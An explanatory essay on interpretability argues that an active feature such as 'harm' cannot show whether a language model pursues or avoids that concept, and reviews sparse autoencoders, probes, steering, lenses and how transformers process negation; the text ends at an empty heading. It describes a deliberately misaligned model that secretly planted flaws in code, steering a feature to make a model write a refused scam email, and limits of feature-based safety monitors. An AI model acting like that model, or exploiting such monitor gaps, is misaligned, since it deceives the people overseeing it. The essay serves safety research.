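# Distinguishing pursuit of a concept from avoidance of it in neural feature activations

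## Features, concept vectors and the idea of reading a goal from them

Language models represent concepts in their internal activations, and researchers have methods that list which concepts are active while a model works. Such a list can leave out whether the model is pursuing a concept or avoiding it, which a safety monitor needs to know. Suppose two models read a chemical plant's safety plan and look for the same weak points, one to prevent harm to the workers and the other to cause it. Both models have to represent harm to do this, so an observer who sees only that "harm" is active in both cannot tell which is which. How much of the missing information better methods can recover depends on what those methods measure.

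### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict how a text continues. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a long vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings information to a token from the tokens before it. In "the river bank", for example, it can carry information about "river" to the position of "bank", so that the vector there represents land beside water rather than a lender. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the token's running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Since every layer uses and updates the residual stream, it is the natural place to look for what the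 model has computed so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the next token from those scores.

An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at a given layer and token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each layer and token.

### Features and their labels

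A single one of those numbers rarely has a meaning a person could name, because most respond to many unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns of proportions across all the numbers. Their working assumption is that a model stores a concept by adding more or less of that concept's pattern to the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a reason to expect this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). If many parts of a network can produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, sharing one direction is efficient, like using a common format in well-organised code. A feature is a direction, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that responds to one recognisable concept.

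The dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock. For an activation $x$,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i , \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the coefficient $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards a sum that comes close to $x$ and penalises large or numerous coefficients, without specifying which concepts to find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving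 up to 35% unexplained. Newer SAEs, such as those used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), zero out every coefficient below a threshold or keep only the largest few, but their reconstructions are still imperfect.

The coefficients in the equation cannot be negative, so a harm feature can be inactive or active to some degree, but it cannot represent "minus harm". If a model represents the absence of harm, or represents harm as a reason against an action, an SAE can capture this only through another feature, if at all.

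The features an SAE learns have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. One feature in Sonnet was named "Golden Gate Bridge" because the texts that activated it most strongly were about that bridge. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to check a name, in which a language model marks which texts in a set contain the proposed concept and researchers compare those marks with the feature's actual values.

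A label made this way records what the feature responds to, but not what the model does in response. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this difference to two long-standing ideas about what gives a mental state its content. One is information, meaning what causes the state, and the other is use, meaning what the state causes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across features from four models, they found that labels written from activating texts generally predicted a feature's effect on the output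 less well than labels written from the output itself. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description of what activates it.

The same gap appears with harm. Templeton and colleagues found a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. When a prompt asked Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, they estimated that this feature contributed most to the word "cannot" in the reply. The name "harm" fairly describes what activates the feature, but not its role in producing the refusal.

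The strength of a feature is also a weak guide to its importance. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the California feature was only the 97th most active across the prompt, yet removing it had one of the largest effects on the answer. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that important features can rank far down a list sorted by strength.

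### Concept vectors and probes

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can do without a dictionary. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, builds concept vectors by subtraction. The model reads "Tell me about" followed by a word, the experimenter records the activation just before the answer, and then subtracts the average activation for a set $B$ of other words:

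$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h_b$$

The subtraction removes what all such prompts share, such as their format, and leaves what is particular to the concept $c$. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 100 ordinary nouns as the baseline. Where one word does not capture the concept, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) averages activations over 20 texts that exemplify it and subtracts the average over 20 texts that exemplify a contrasting one. The projection of a new activation onto $v_c$ measures how much of the concept the activation contains.

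The comparison texts determine what the vector measures. If an experimenter compares texts about injury with texts about gardening, the vector measures whether a text is about injury, so a plan to injure people and a plan to protect them will probably both score high. Comparing plans to injure with plans to protect should cancel the shared subject and leave the difference between them, provided the model stores that difference as a direction. Applying the same subtraction to negated sentences and their affirmative versions yields a negation direction.

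A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as texts about cats and texts not about cats, until a high sum reliably indicates that the concept is present. Probes are hard to improve on when the concept is chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison over 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. In their view, SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. But probes can pick up information that is present in the activation but that the model never uses. They also need examples with known answers, which are harder to get for goals than for cats because, as Chalmers points out, there is usually no independent record of what the system's goals were.

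### Interventions and lenses

Steering means adding a vector $v$ to a model's activations $h$, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. The experimenter replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the sign and strength of the change. With an SAE, one can also hold a single feature at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a scam-email feature at ten times its observed maximum, Sonnet wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour at a strength it never reaches naturally, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

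Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations in one run with those from another, to find what causes a difference between the two. In an experiment Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's input for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece until the answer came back, which showed which activations carried the fact.

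The logit lens interprets a vector from an earlier layer by projecting it directly onto the model's vocabulary with the unembedding matrix, which normally acts only on the final layer. According to *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It works well in late layers and poorly in early ones, because the meaning of a direction can change between layers.

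The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that change. It reads an activation as the words it makes the model more likely to say later. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$ they compute how a tiny change in the residual stream there would alter the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the readout is

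$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is a rescaling step and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens back. The product is a ranked list of words. Because the list comes from effects on output, a word on it reflects use and not just triggers, but only use of one sort, the tendency to say the word sooner or later. A model can say "harm" in a threat and in a warning.

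The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and it returns them as an unordered bag. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Nanda reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and expects the tool to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, though with misses and false positives. The LessWrong post reports a failure to replicate on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

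### What it would mean to read a goal

A feature-level reading is an account of what a model is thinking or wants, based on which features are active and how strongly. Chalmers sketches the first step, feature logging, which connects an SAE to a model as it runs and records the active features at every token. The reader then infers the model's thoughts or goals from the log. For example, if "deception", "oversight" and "harm" recur in the log, the reader concludes that the model intends to deceive its overseers and do harm.

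Reading a model's goal from its internal state would avoid two problems with inferring it from behaviour. The first is that a model with a bad goal may write nothing suspicious, particularly during a test. The second is that there is no agreed list of drives for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this makes their goals harder to infer from behaviour than those of animals, for which one can start from feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating.

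Researchers already read goals from features in this way. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic researchers had misaligned on purpose, so that it put hidden flaws in the programs it wrote. Even when a user asked for routine programming help, the model's J-lens list contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's list contained no such words. Anthropic took the words as evidence of a malicious goal. That conclusion is reasonable here, but the researchers already knew what the training had done.

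Inferring a goal from active concepts requires working out how the concepts are combined and what attitude the model takes toward the result. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. Propositions combine concepts into something true or false, and attitudes include believing a proposition or having it as a goal. He notes that when "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a full proposition would leave open whether the model wants it, expects it or is only supposing it.

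### Five things to do with a concept

Everyday talk of a model "thinking about harm" runs together at least five different things.

| | An example with harm | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "The inquiry studied harm to workers." | The topic |
| Deny | "The leak harmed nobody." | A claim that no harm occurred |
| Prohibit | "Do not harm the workers." | A rule against harm |
| Pursue | A model opens a valve because the gas will injure people. | Harm counts for the option |
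| Avoid | A model keeps the valve shut because the gas would injure people. | Harm counts against the option |

A sentence can mention, deny or prohibit something. Denial and prohibition usually involve polarity, which is whether a clause affirms or negates its content. Pursuit and avoidance are patterns in how a model chooses, and they differ in the sign of the goal, which is whether the concept counts for or against an outcome. For example, a model might score its options, with the expected harm of each entering the score at some weight $w$. The model pursues harm if $w$ is positive and avoids it if $w$ is negative. If $w$ is zero, the model may still represent harm in great detail, but this doesn't affect its choice. Real models need not contain such a number, because the sign describes a pattern in their choices, however the network produces it.

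The polarity of a phrase (whether it is affirmative or negated) is easy to confuse with the sign of a goal (whether it is to pursue or avoid something), because people often use "not" to state what they want to avoid. But "leave no survivors" is an instruction to cause harm, even though it is negated, and "keep everyone safe from harm" is an affirmative instruction to avoid it. A model can also write "I will not harm anyone" and then do something harmful.

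## Why an active concept does not show whether a goal seeks or avoids it

The two models reading the chemical plant's safety plan both had to represent harm, although their goals were opposite. The general argument has four steps:

1. To avoid X in unfamiliar situations, a system must predict how much X each option would cause.
2. To pursue X in unfamiliar situations, a system must make the same predictions.
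3. Pursuit and avoidance differ in how those predictions affect the system's choices.
4. The activation of a feature for X reflects the prediction, but not its effect on the choice.

A feature for X can take the same values in a system that pursues X and in one that avoids it. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Chalmers's "kill" and "humans" example is a short version of this argument. He also points out that believing a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal, though both involve the concept of war.

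### Do avoidance and pursuit need the same predictions?

A model can avoid some harms without predicting them. If it refuses every question about gas valves, it will never help anyone cause harm with one, even if it has no information about what gas does to people. But blanket rules like this miss dangers nobody foresaw and block harmless requests. The argument applies to models that decide case by case.

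A model might also track safety instead of harm, but an active "safety" feature would still not show whether the model pursues harm or avoids it. A model that avoids harm could use the feature to favour plans with a high safety value, and a model that pursues harm could use the same feature to favour plans with a low one.

The claim that both systems need the same predictions is less secure. A cautious model can often drop a plan as soon as it looks dangerous, whereas a saboteur has to work out how to cause the harm and so may represent it in more detail. But a safety inspector who wants to close every gap has to think through possible attacks about as thoroughly as an attacker would. How much the representations overlap probably depends on the task.

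There is some evidence of overlap in real models. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares the SAE features active when a text warns about a security vulnerability with those active when the vulnerable code itself appears. Several features, including feature 8684, were strongly active in both. Of 47 strongly active candidates, 11 passed a statistical filter designed to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. The paper concludes that the model has failed to separate "describing X" from "performing X". This goes further than the evidence, because other features could be active in only one of the two contexts. The paper also compares describing with doing, which is not quite the same as comparing avoidance with pursuit.

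### Two agents and two plans

Suppose the predictions really are the same. Let $f$ be the harm an agent predicts from a plan, and let the agent value the plan at

$$V = w f$$

where $w$ is again the weight on harm. One agent has $w = +1$ and the other has $w = -1$. Both consider the same two plans.

| | Predicted harm $f$ | Value when $w = +1$ | Value when $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
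| Plan B | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Each agent picks the plan it values more, so the agent with $w = +1$ chooses B and the agent with $w = -1$ chooses A. An observer who records only the harm feature gets 0.1 for plan A and 0.9 for plan B from both agents, so neither the average nor the peak distinguishes them. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would go off for both agents when they consider plan B, though only the agent with $w = +1$ would carry it out. An agent with $w = 0$ would produce the same readings and choose on some other basis.

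Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a system that does almost exactly this arithmetic. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's replies, so that training can push the language model toward replies people prefer. Zhang and colleagues kept the first half of a Llama 3 model, passed its activation at the last token through an SAE, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

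$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

One feature responds to advice about hacking, credit-card theft and concealing crimes, and its weight after training was $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. Another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and its weight was $+7.06 \times 10^{-4}$. Since SAE feature activations are never negative, only the weights show that the first feature lowers the model's score and the second raises it. Changing the sign of the crime feature's weight would make the model reward criminal advice without changing the feature's activation on any text. In a milder edit, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, which raised the scores of safe replies to safety-related prompts and left other scores largely unchanged.

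This demonstration is clear, but it depends on editing a weight after training. Training also adjusted the layers below the SAE, so a reward model trained from the start on the opposite preferences might well have had different feature activations. The reward model also connects its features to the score through a single set of weights, whereas a feature in the middle layers of a chat model affects the output through many later layers, and its effect can depend on what else is active.

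### Where the sign can be

If $w$ is not in the harm feature, it could be in the model's weights. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from attitudes a system has even when they are inactive, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its inactive ones in its weights. An aversion to harm that a model acquired in training could be inactive in this sense. The weights would then determine how the model responds to predicted harm, and the aversion might never appear in a log of the model's active concepts.

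Changing a goal through the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. A user might tell a model to cause harm and then, in a new conversation, tell the same model to avoid it. If the model chooses differently the second time, something in its activations must differ.

Even for trained goals, the difference must show up in the activations by the final layer. If two models share an unembedding matrix and respond differently to the same input, their final residual streams must differ. In the example, the agents have the same $f$ for plan B but opposite values of $V$, and each has to compute $V$ before choosing.

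The argument therefore applies to the feature for X, and to lists of such features, but not to activations as a whole. An observer who could read both $f$ and $V$ could compare them across several plans. If $V$ rises as $f$ rises, and nothing else explains the rise, the agent is pursuing harm. But nobody designed a language model to have a $V$, so an observer would first have to find out whether it has one and where it is.

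### Why an "avoid" feature is not enough

Adding a feature for avoidance to the log would not solve the problem, because the set of active features does not show which concept the avoidance applies to. For example, the instructions "avoid harm and help the user" and "avoid helping and harm the user" require opposite behaviour, but both activate the set {avoid, help, harm}.

This is an old objection to neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a set of active units does not capture how the parts of a thought are arranged. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same three concepts. Separate units for roles, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient (the one acted on), would distinguish these short sentences, but the same six units would be active for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally"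 and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". A network could have still more specific units, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but they argued that it would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences.

Separate features could also distinguish some goals. A dictionary with features for "harm to avoid" and "help to give" would distinguish the two instructions above, though it would need two features per concept. More complicated goals are harder. "Avoid helping the contractor injure the workers" depends on who does what to whom. With just 1,000 possible agents, 1,000 acts and 1,000 people acted on, each combination either sought or avoided, a dictionary would need two billion features, about 60 times as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. It is therefore reasonable to hope for dedicated features for common goals, such as refusing to help with weapons,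 but not for every goal a model might have.

Unlike a set of active features, a feature log records the token at which each feature was active. While a model reads "avoid harm and help the user", the log would probably show "avoid" next to "harm", with "help" a little later. These positions are useful when the goal is written in the text, but much less so when the model is weighing a plan several pages later, because all three concepts may then be active at the same token.

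Fodor and Pylyshyn's wider conclusion about networks has many critics. Long before he worked on interpretability, Chalmers argued in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) that they underestimated distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units, rather than a single unit, represents each item. Language models can now usually tell who loves whom in such sentences, so their activations must encode the arrangement in some form. In his later paper, Chalmers describes how Feng and colleagues recovered some of it. They trained one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes let them recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". They could detect the pairing because a name and its country had matching values in a particular part of the activation space. Chalmers notes that the method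 is still far from open-ended because it covers only relations that the researchers chose in advance.

The objection still applies to the observer's list of active features. Even if the model represents harm as something to avoid, the list can omit that information.

### Not wanting harm and wanting no harm

Someone can believe, hope or suppose that it will rain, and the content of the thought is the same in each case. Chalmers cites a format that the philosopher David Lewis proposed for recording someone's mental states, in which each entry gives an attitude (belief or desire), a degree, a time and a proposition. A feature log gives a concept, a strength and a time, but no attitude. The strength doesn't measure how much the model desires something, since a feature for harm can be strongly active because the text is full of harm, whatever the model wants.

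Negation can apply to either an attitude or its content. "The model wants there to be no harm" negates the content, while "it is not the case that the model wants harm" negates the attitude. English word order can hide this difference. "I don't want anyone to get hurt" usually means that the speaker wants everyone to stay safe, even though "not" comes before "want". Taken literally, it means only that the speaker has no desire for anyone to get hurt, which is also true of things that have no desires at all, such as a stone.

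A dispute in metaethics shows how easily a theory can lose distinctions of this kind. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe facts. On a simple version of this view, "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" amounts to "Jon disapproves of murdering". Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, objected that the translation has too few places for a "not". Schroeder (2008), in *how expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, sets the versions side by side:

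| Where the "not" goes | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of murdering. |
| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | (no equivalent) |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

In the middle row, Jon has considered murder and thinks it is permissible. This differs from having no view about it, and from thinking it obligatory. The word "disapproves" combines "thinks" and "wrong", so "not" can no longer go between them.

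An inactive harm feature suggests only that the model isn't representing harm at that moment. The feature has no separate activation value for considering harm and being indifferent to it, or for considering harm and opposing it.

These possibilities are easy to confuse in claims about safety. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, show that the three negations form an order from weak to strong, in which each stronger one rules out a case that the weaker one allows. Applied to a model and harm, the order looks like this:

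| Claim about the model | Could it never have weighed harm? | Could it be indifferent ($w = 0$)? | Could it oppose harm ($w < 0$)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not have harm as a goal. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has weighed harm and does not count it in a plan's favour. | No | Yes | Yes |
| It has the absence of harm as a goal. | No | No | Yes |

Showing that a model has no harmful goal establishes only the top row. An indifferent model also satisfies that row, but it would still carry out a harmful plan if that plan were slightly more useful than the alternative. The example with two agents leaves out this case because it allows only $w = +1$ and $w = -1$. Schwartz and Hom make a similar observation about a strict utilitarian who thinks every act is either required or forbidden, which leaves no middle category of merely permissible acts.

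Expressivists have tried to fill the gap by adding a second attitude, tolerance, for things a person considers permissible. Schroeder objects that this doesn't explain why tolerating murder conflicts with disapproving of it. Two beliefs or two intentions conflict when their contents conflict, but these two attitudes have the same content, so the expressivist is only assuming that they conflict. Similarly, labeling one feature "seeks harm" and another "avoids harm" does not make them opposites, and nothing in the SAE prevents both from being active at once. To show that they are opposites, a researcher has to show that they push the model's choices in opposite directions.

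Schwartz and Hom trace the problem to words like "required" and "forbidden" rather than to expressivism. On their analysis, these words contain a hidden "in all ways" or "in some ways". Who is right matters little for reading a model's goals, because having no view, being indifferent and being opposed are different states on either account.

### Where the argument weakens

The argument shows that a concept's activation *can* be the same under opposite goals, but a real model's features may still differ between those goals, and there are several reasons to expect that they do.

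Training may produce features dedicated to avoiding something. This is plausible for common kinds of harm, because developers train chat models heavily to refuse harmful requests. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes several candidates, including a "content moderation gate" that covers nearly every category of harm and others for disinformation and institutional fraud. Such features could be closer to "harm, therefore refuse" than to "harm". But their activations can be hard to interpret. The one for institutional harm was also active on many kinds of benign prompt, and only slightly more active on prompts the model refused (a ratio of 1.09). Refusing a request is also narrower than avoiding harm. A model could refuse to explain fraud to a user and still commit it while working on its own task.

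A feature may also track what the model itself is about to do. Chalmers notes that the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, which it can be without using the concept of sycophancy. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a related case from an experiment that varied what a prompt told a model about a country and its norms. Some prompts stated a norm that contradicted the true one, and the model could go along with the stated norm or resist it. In a Qwen model, one feature was active in 60% of cases with a contradictory norm and 19% of cases with a true one. Within each type of case, the feature was active more often when the answer went against the norm. With a contradictory norm, it was active in 89% of the answers that resisted the norm and 37% of those that didn't. With a true norm, it was active in 65% of the answers that departed from the norm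 and 17% of those that followed it.

This is the best evidence here against a strong version of the argument, because the feature carries information about the model's choice as well as the topic. The signal is still noisy, as the 37% shows, and in other models the information was spread across more features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single feature scored 0.62 in Llama and 0.66 in Gemma at separating resisting from non-resisting answers. All active features together scored 0.72 and 0.79, and a probe on the full activation scored 0.78 and 0.83. The features therefore lacked some of the information about the choice that the full activations contained.

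The two agents produce identical readings only while they face the same plans, and their choices soon take them into different situations. Suppose each spends half its time comparing plans A and B and the other half carrying out the one it chose. While comparing, both have an average harm reading of 0.5. While acting, the agent that pursues harm has a reading of 0.9 and the one that avoids it has a reading of 0.1. Their averages over the whole period are 0.7 and 0.3, so an observer who recorded both stages could tell them apart.

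The observer would need to know what options each agent had, though. The avoiding agent might work at a dangerous plant where the only available plans have predicted harms of 0.8 and 0.9. Even if it always picked the safer one, its average reading would be about 0.83, higher than the pursuing agent's 0.7. An agent that dislikes harm may also choose plan B if it is useful enough, and have a reading of 0.9 while carrying it out. An observer who corrects for all this by comparing each chosen plan with the alternatives is inferring the goal from the agent's choices, and using the harm feature only to measure how harmful each plan was.

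## How a transformer computes "not X"

A harm feature can have the same activation in a model that pursues harm and in one that avoids it. Negation raises a simpler version of this problem, which researchers can test because they know the right answers. "An animal that is an amphibian" and "an animal that is not an amphibian" use the same concept but need different completions. A model that completes both correctly must treat "amphibian" differently at some point between reading the word and answering. Negation concerns whether a concept is affirmed or denied, so studying it cannot establish whether a model pursues that concept, but it does show what can happen to a concept's activation when the concept rules out an answer.

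Negation is also harder to compute than many facts. A model can complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up evidence, because "Colosseum" and "country" each raise the score of "Italy". Adding doesn't work for "not an amphibian", because "not" doesn't raise the score of any particular animal and "amphibian" raises the score of frogs.

Early language models mostly failed to handle negation. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found that Google's BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every simple affirmative sentence ("A robin is a bird") but in none of the negated ones, although it did well on a few negated sentences that sounded more natural. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models made more errors than smaller ones when completing negated facts, and that only models trained to follow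 instructions beat chance at reasoning from negated sentences.

### Reacting to "not" and still answering wrongly

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 162 questions about animals, materials, countries and other everyday subjects, and put each into four templates to make 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is affirmative ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") and the other is negated ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a"). Each has a one-word answer, here "frog" and "dog". They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters, all without chat training.

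Let $\Delta(P)$ be the score a model gives "dog" minus the score it gives "frog" after the prompt $P$. The model gets the negated prompt $P_-$ right if $\Delta(P_-) > 0$. It is sensitive to the negation if

$$\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$$

where $P_+$ is the affirmative prompt. In other words, "not" has to move the model's preference towards "dog", but it can do so by any amount.

| Model | Correct on affirmative prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Sensitive to "not" |
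|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The last two columns are compatible because a preference can shift without reversing. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by six points after the affirmative prompt and by one point after the negated prompt. The word "not" has reduced the lead, but the model still answers "frog".

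With two candidate answers, a score near 50% could also come from guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first and then recovered, whereas a model that guessed would have stayed near 50%. They infer that the model learned a bias towards the affirmative answer early in training.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar weakness in newer chat models. They took questions from six existing benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" This gave them 105,048 pairs after filtering. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic's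 Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 39.7% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. When models did change their answer, the new one was the right kind of thing, such as another city, 87–98% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident of it.

But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may respond as if the "not" were a mistake. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical or ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Since even BERT handled more natural negated sentences, the repetition rates probably overstate how often models fail to account for a "not" in ordinary use.

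Models also fail on more ordinary and more important questions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 23 models on 14 ethical scenarios, some endorsed an action 80–97% of the time even when asked whether the agent should *not* do it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) distinguishes ignoring the "not" from overreacting to it, which can happen when a model tends to agree with the way a question is framed. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly depending on whether sentences with the same meaning used a negative prefix or the word "not".

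### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues traced the negated phrase through Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. They considered two ways the network could arrive at "dog". It could raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, which they call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" as a whole and use that to raise the scores of suitable animals, which they call construction. For "not gas", construction would produce something like "solid" or "liquid".

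Attention in the early layers first copies information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". To show this, Zhou and colleagues recorded the activation at that token in both prompts of each pair, reduced it to two dimensions, and fitted a simple classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right on held-out prompts. Adding "not" also moved the activations in roughly the same direction across prompts. They therefore think it plausible that the activation is the sum of one part for "amphibian" and another for "not". If so, the negated concept is still present at its own token.

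A sum like this doesn't yet favour dogs over frogs. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so the negation has to reach that token. To find out which layers carry it there, the researchers blocked attention in a few layers at a time, so that the last token could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. The intervention is fairly mild, because the last token already gives those two tokens 64–80% of its attention. In Llama, blocking attention in the layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Activation patching with attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

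Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to what attention adds at the last token. The words attention promoted most included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". To count such cases, they took the ten most promoted words from each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model mark those related to the negated phrase as a whole. It marked at least one in more than 80% of prompts. When they repeated the procedure with the most strongly suppressed words, the negated concept itself appeared in just over 30% of prompts. For "not in Europe", for example, attention suppressed "Europeans" and "european". They conclude that the models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

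The gap between 80% and 30% is hard to interpret because one match among 90 words was enough to count, and far more words fit "not in Europe" than "Europe", which made evidence of construction easier to find. Both counts peaked at layer 14, close to where blocking attention did the most damage. This is more informative than the gap, since it suggests that the promoted and suppressed words reflect something the model uses.

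In the later layers, feed-forward networks turn this representation into an answer. The researchers looked for SAE features that contributed to the answer. For "operating systems that are not open source", one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But they found interpretable features for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected. In the others, either the features had no clear meaning or the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct accounted for the whole effect. Someone who read only the SAE's features would have missed this step in most prompts.

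Weaker evidence points to a similar location in GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 sentence pairs and found that the attention heads with the most influence on negation were mostly in layers 4 to 6. (Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel.) Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 pairs, so the heads' role in handling negation seems to depend on the text.

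### Where the wrong answer comes from

If the middle layers of Llama compute "not an amphibian", later components must often override the result. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcut heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads promote words that usually occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not".

They tested this by blocking attention in a chosen layer and every layer after it. Those layers could no longer take in information from the rest of the prompt, but their feed-forward networks kept working. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. All six models reached between 64% and 69%, while their accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. This improvement is good evidence that the models had computed more than their original answers showed.

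These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure performance. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut heads cannot be the only cause of failure.

### Keeping the category and changing the preference

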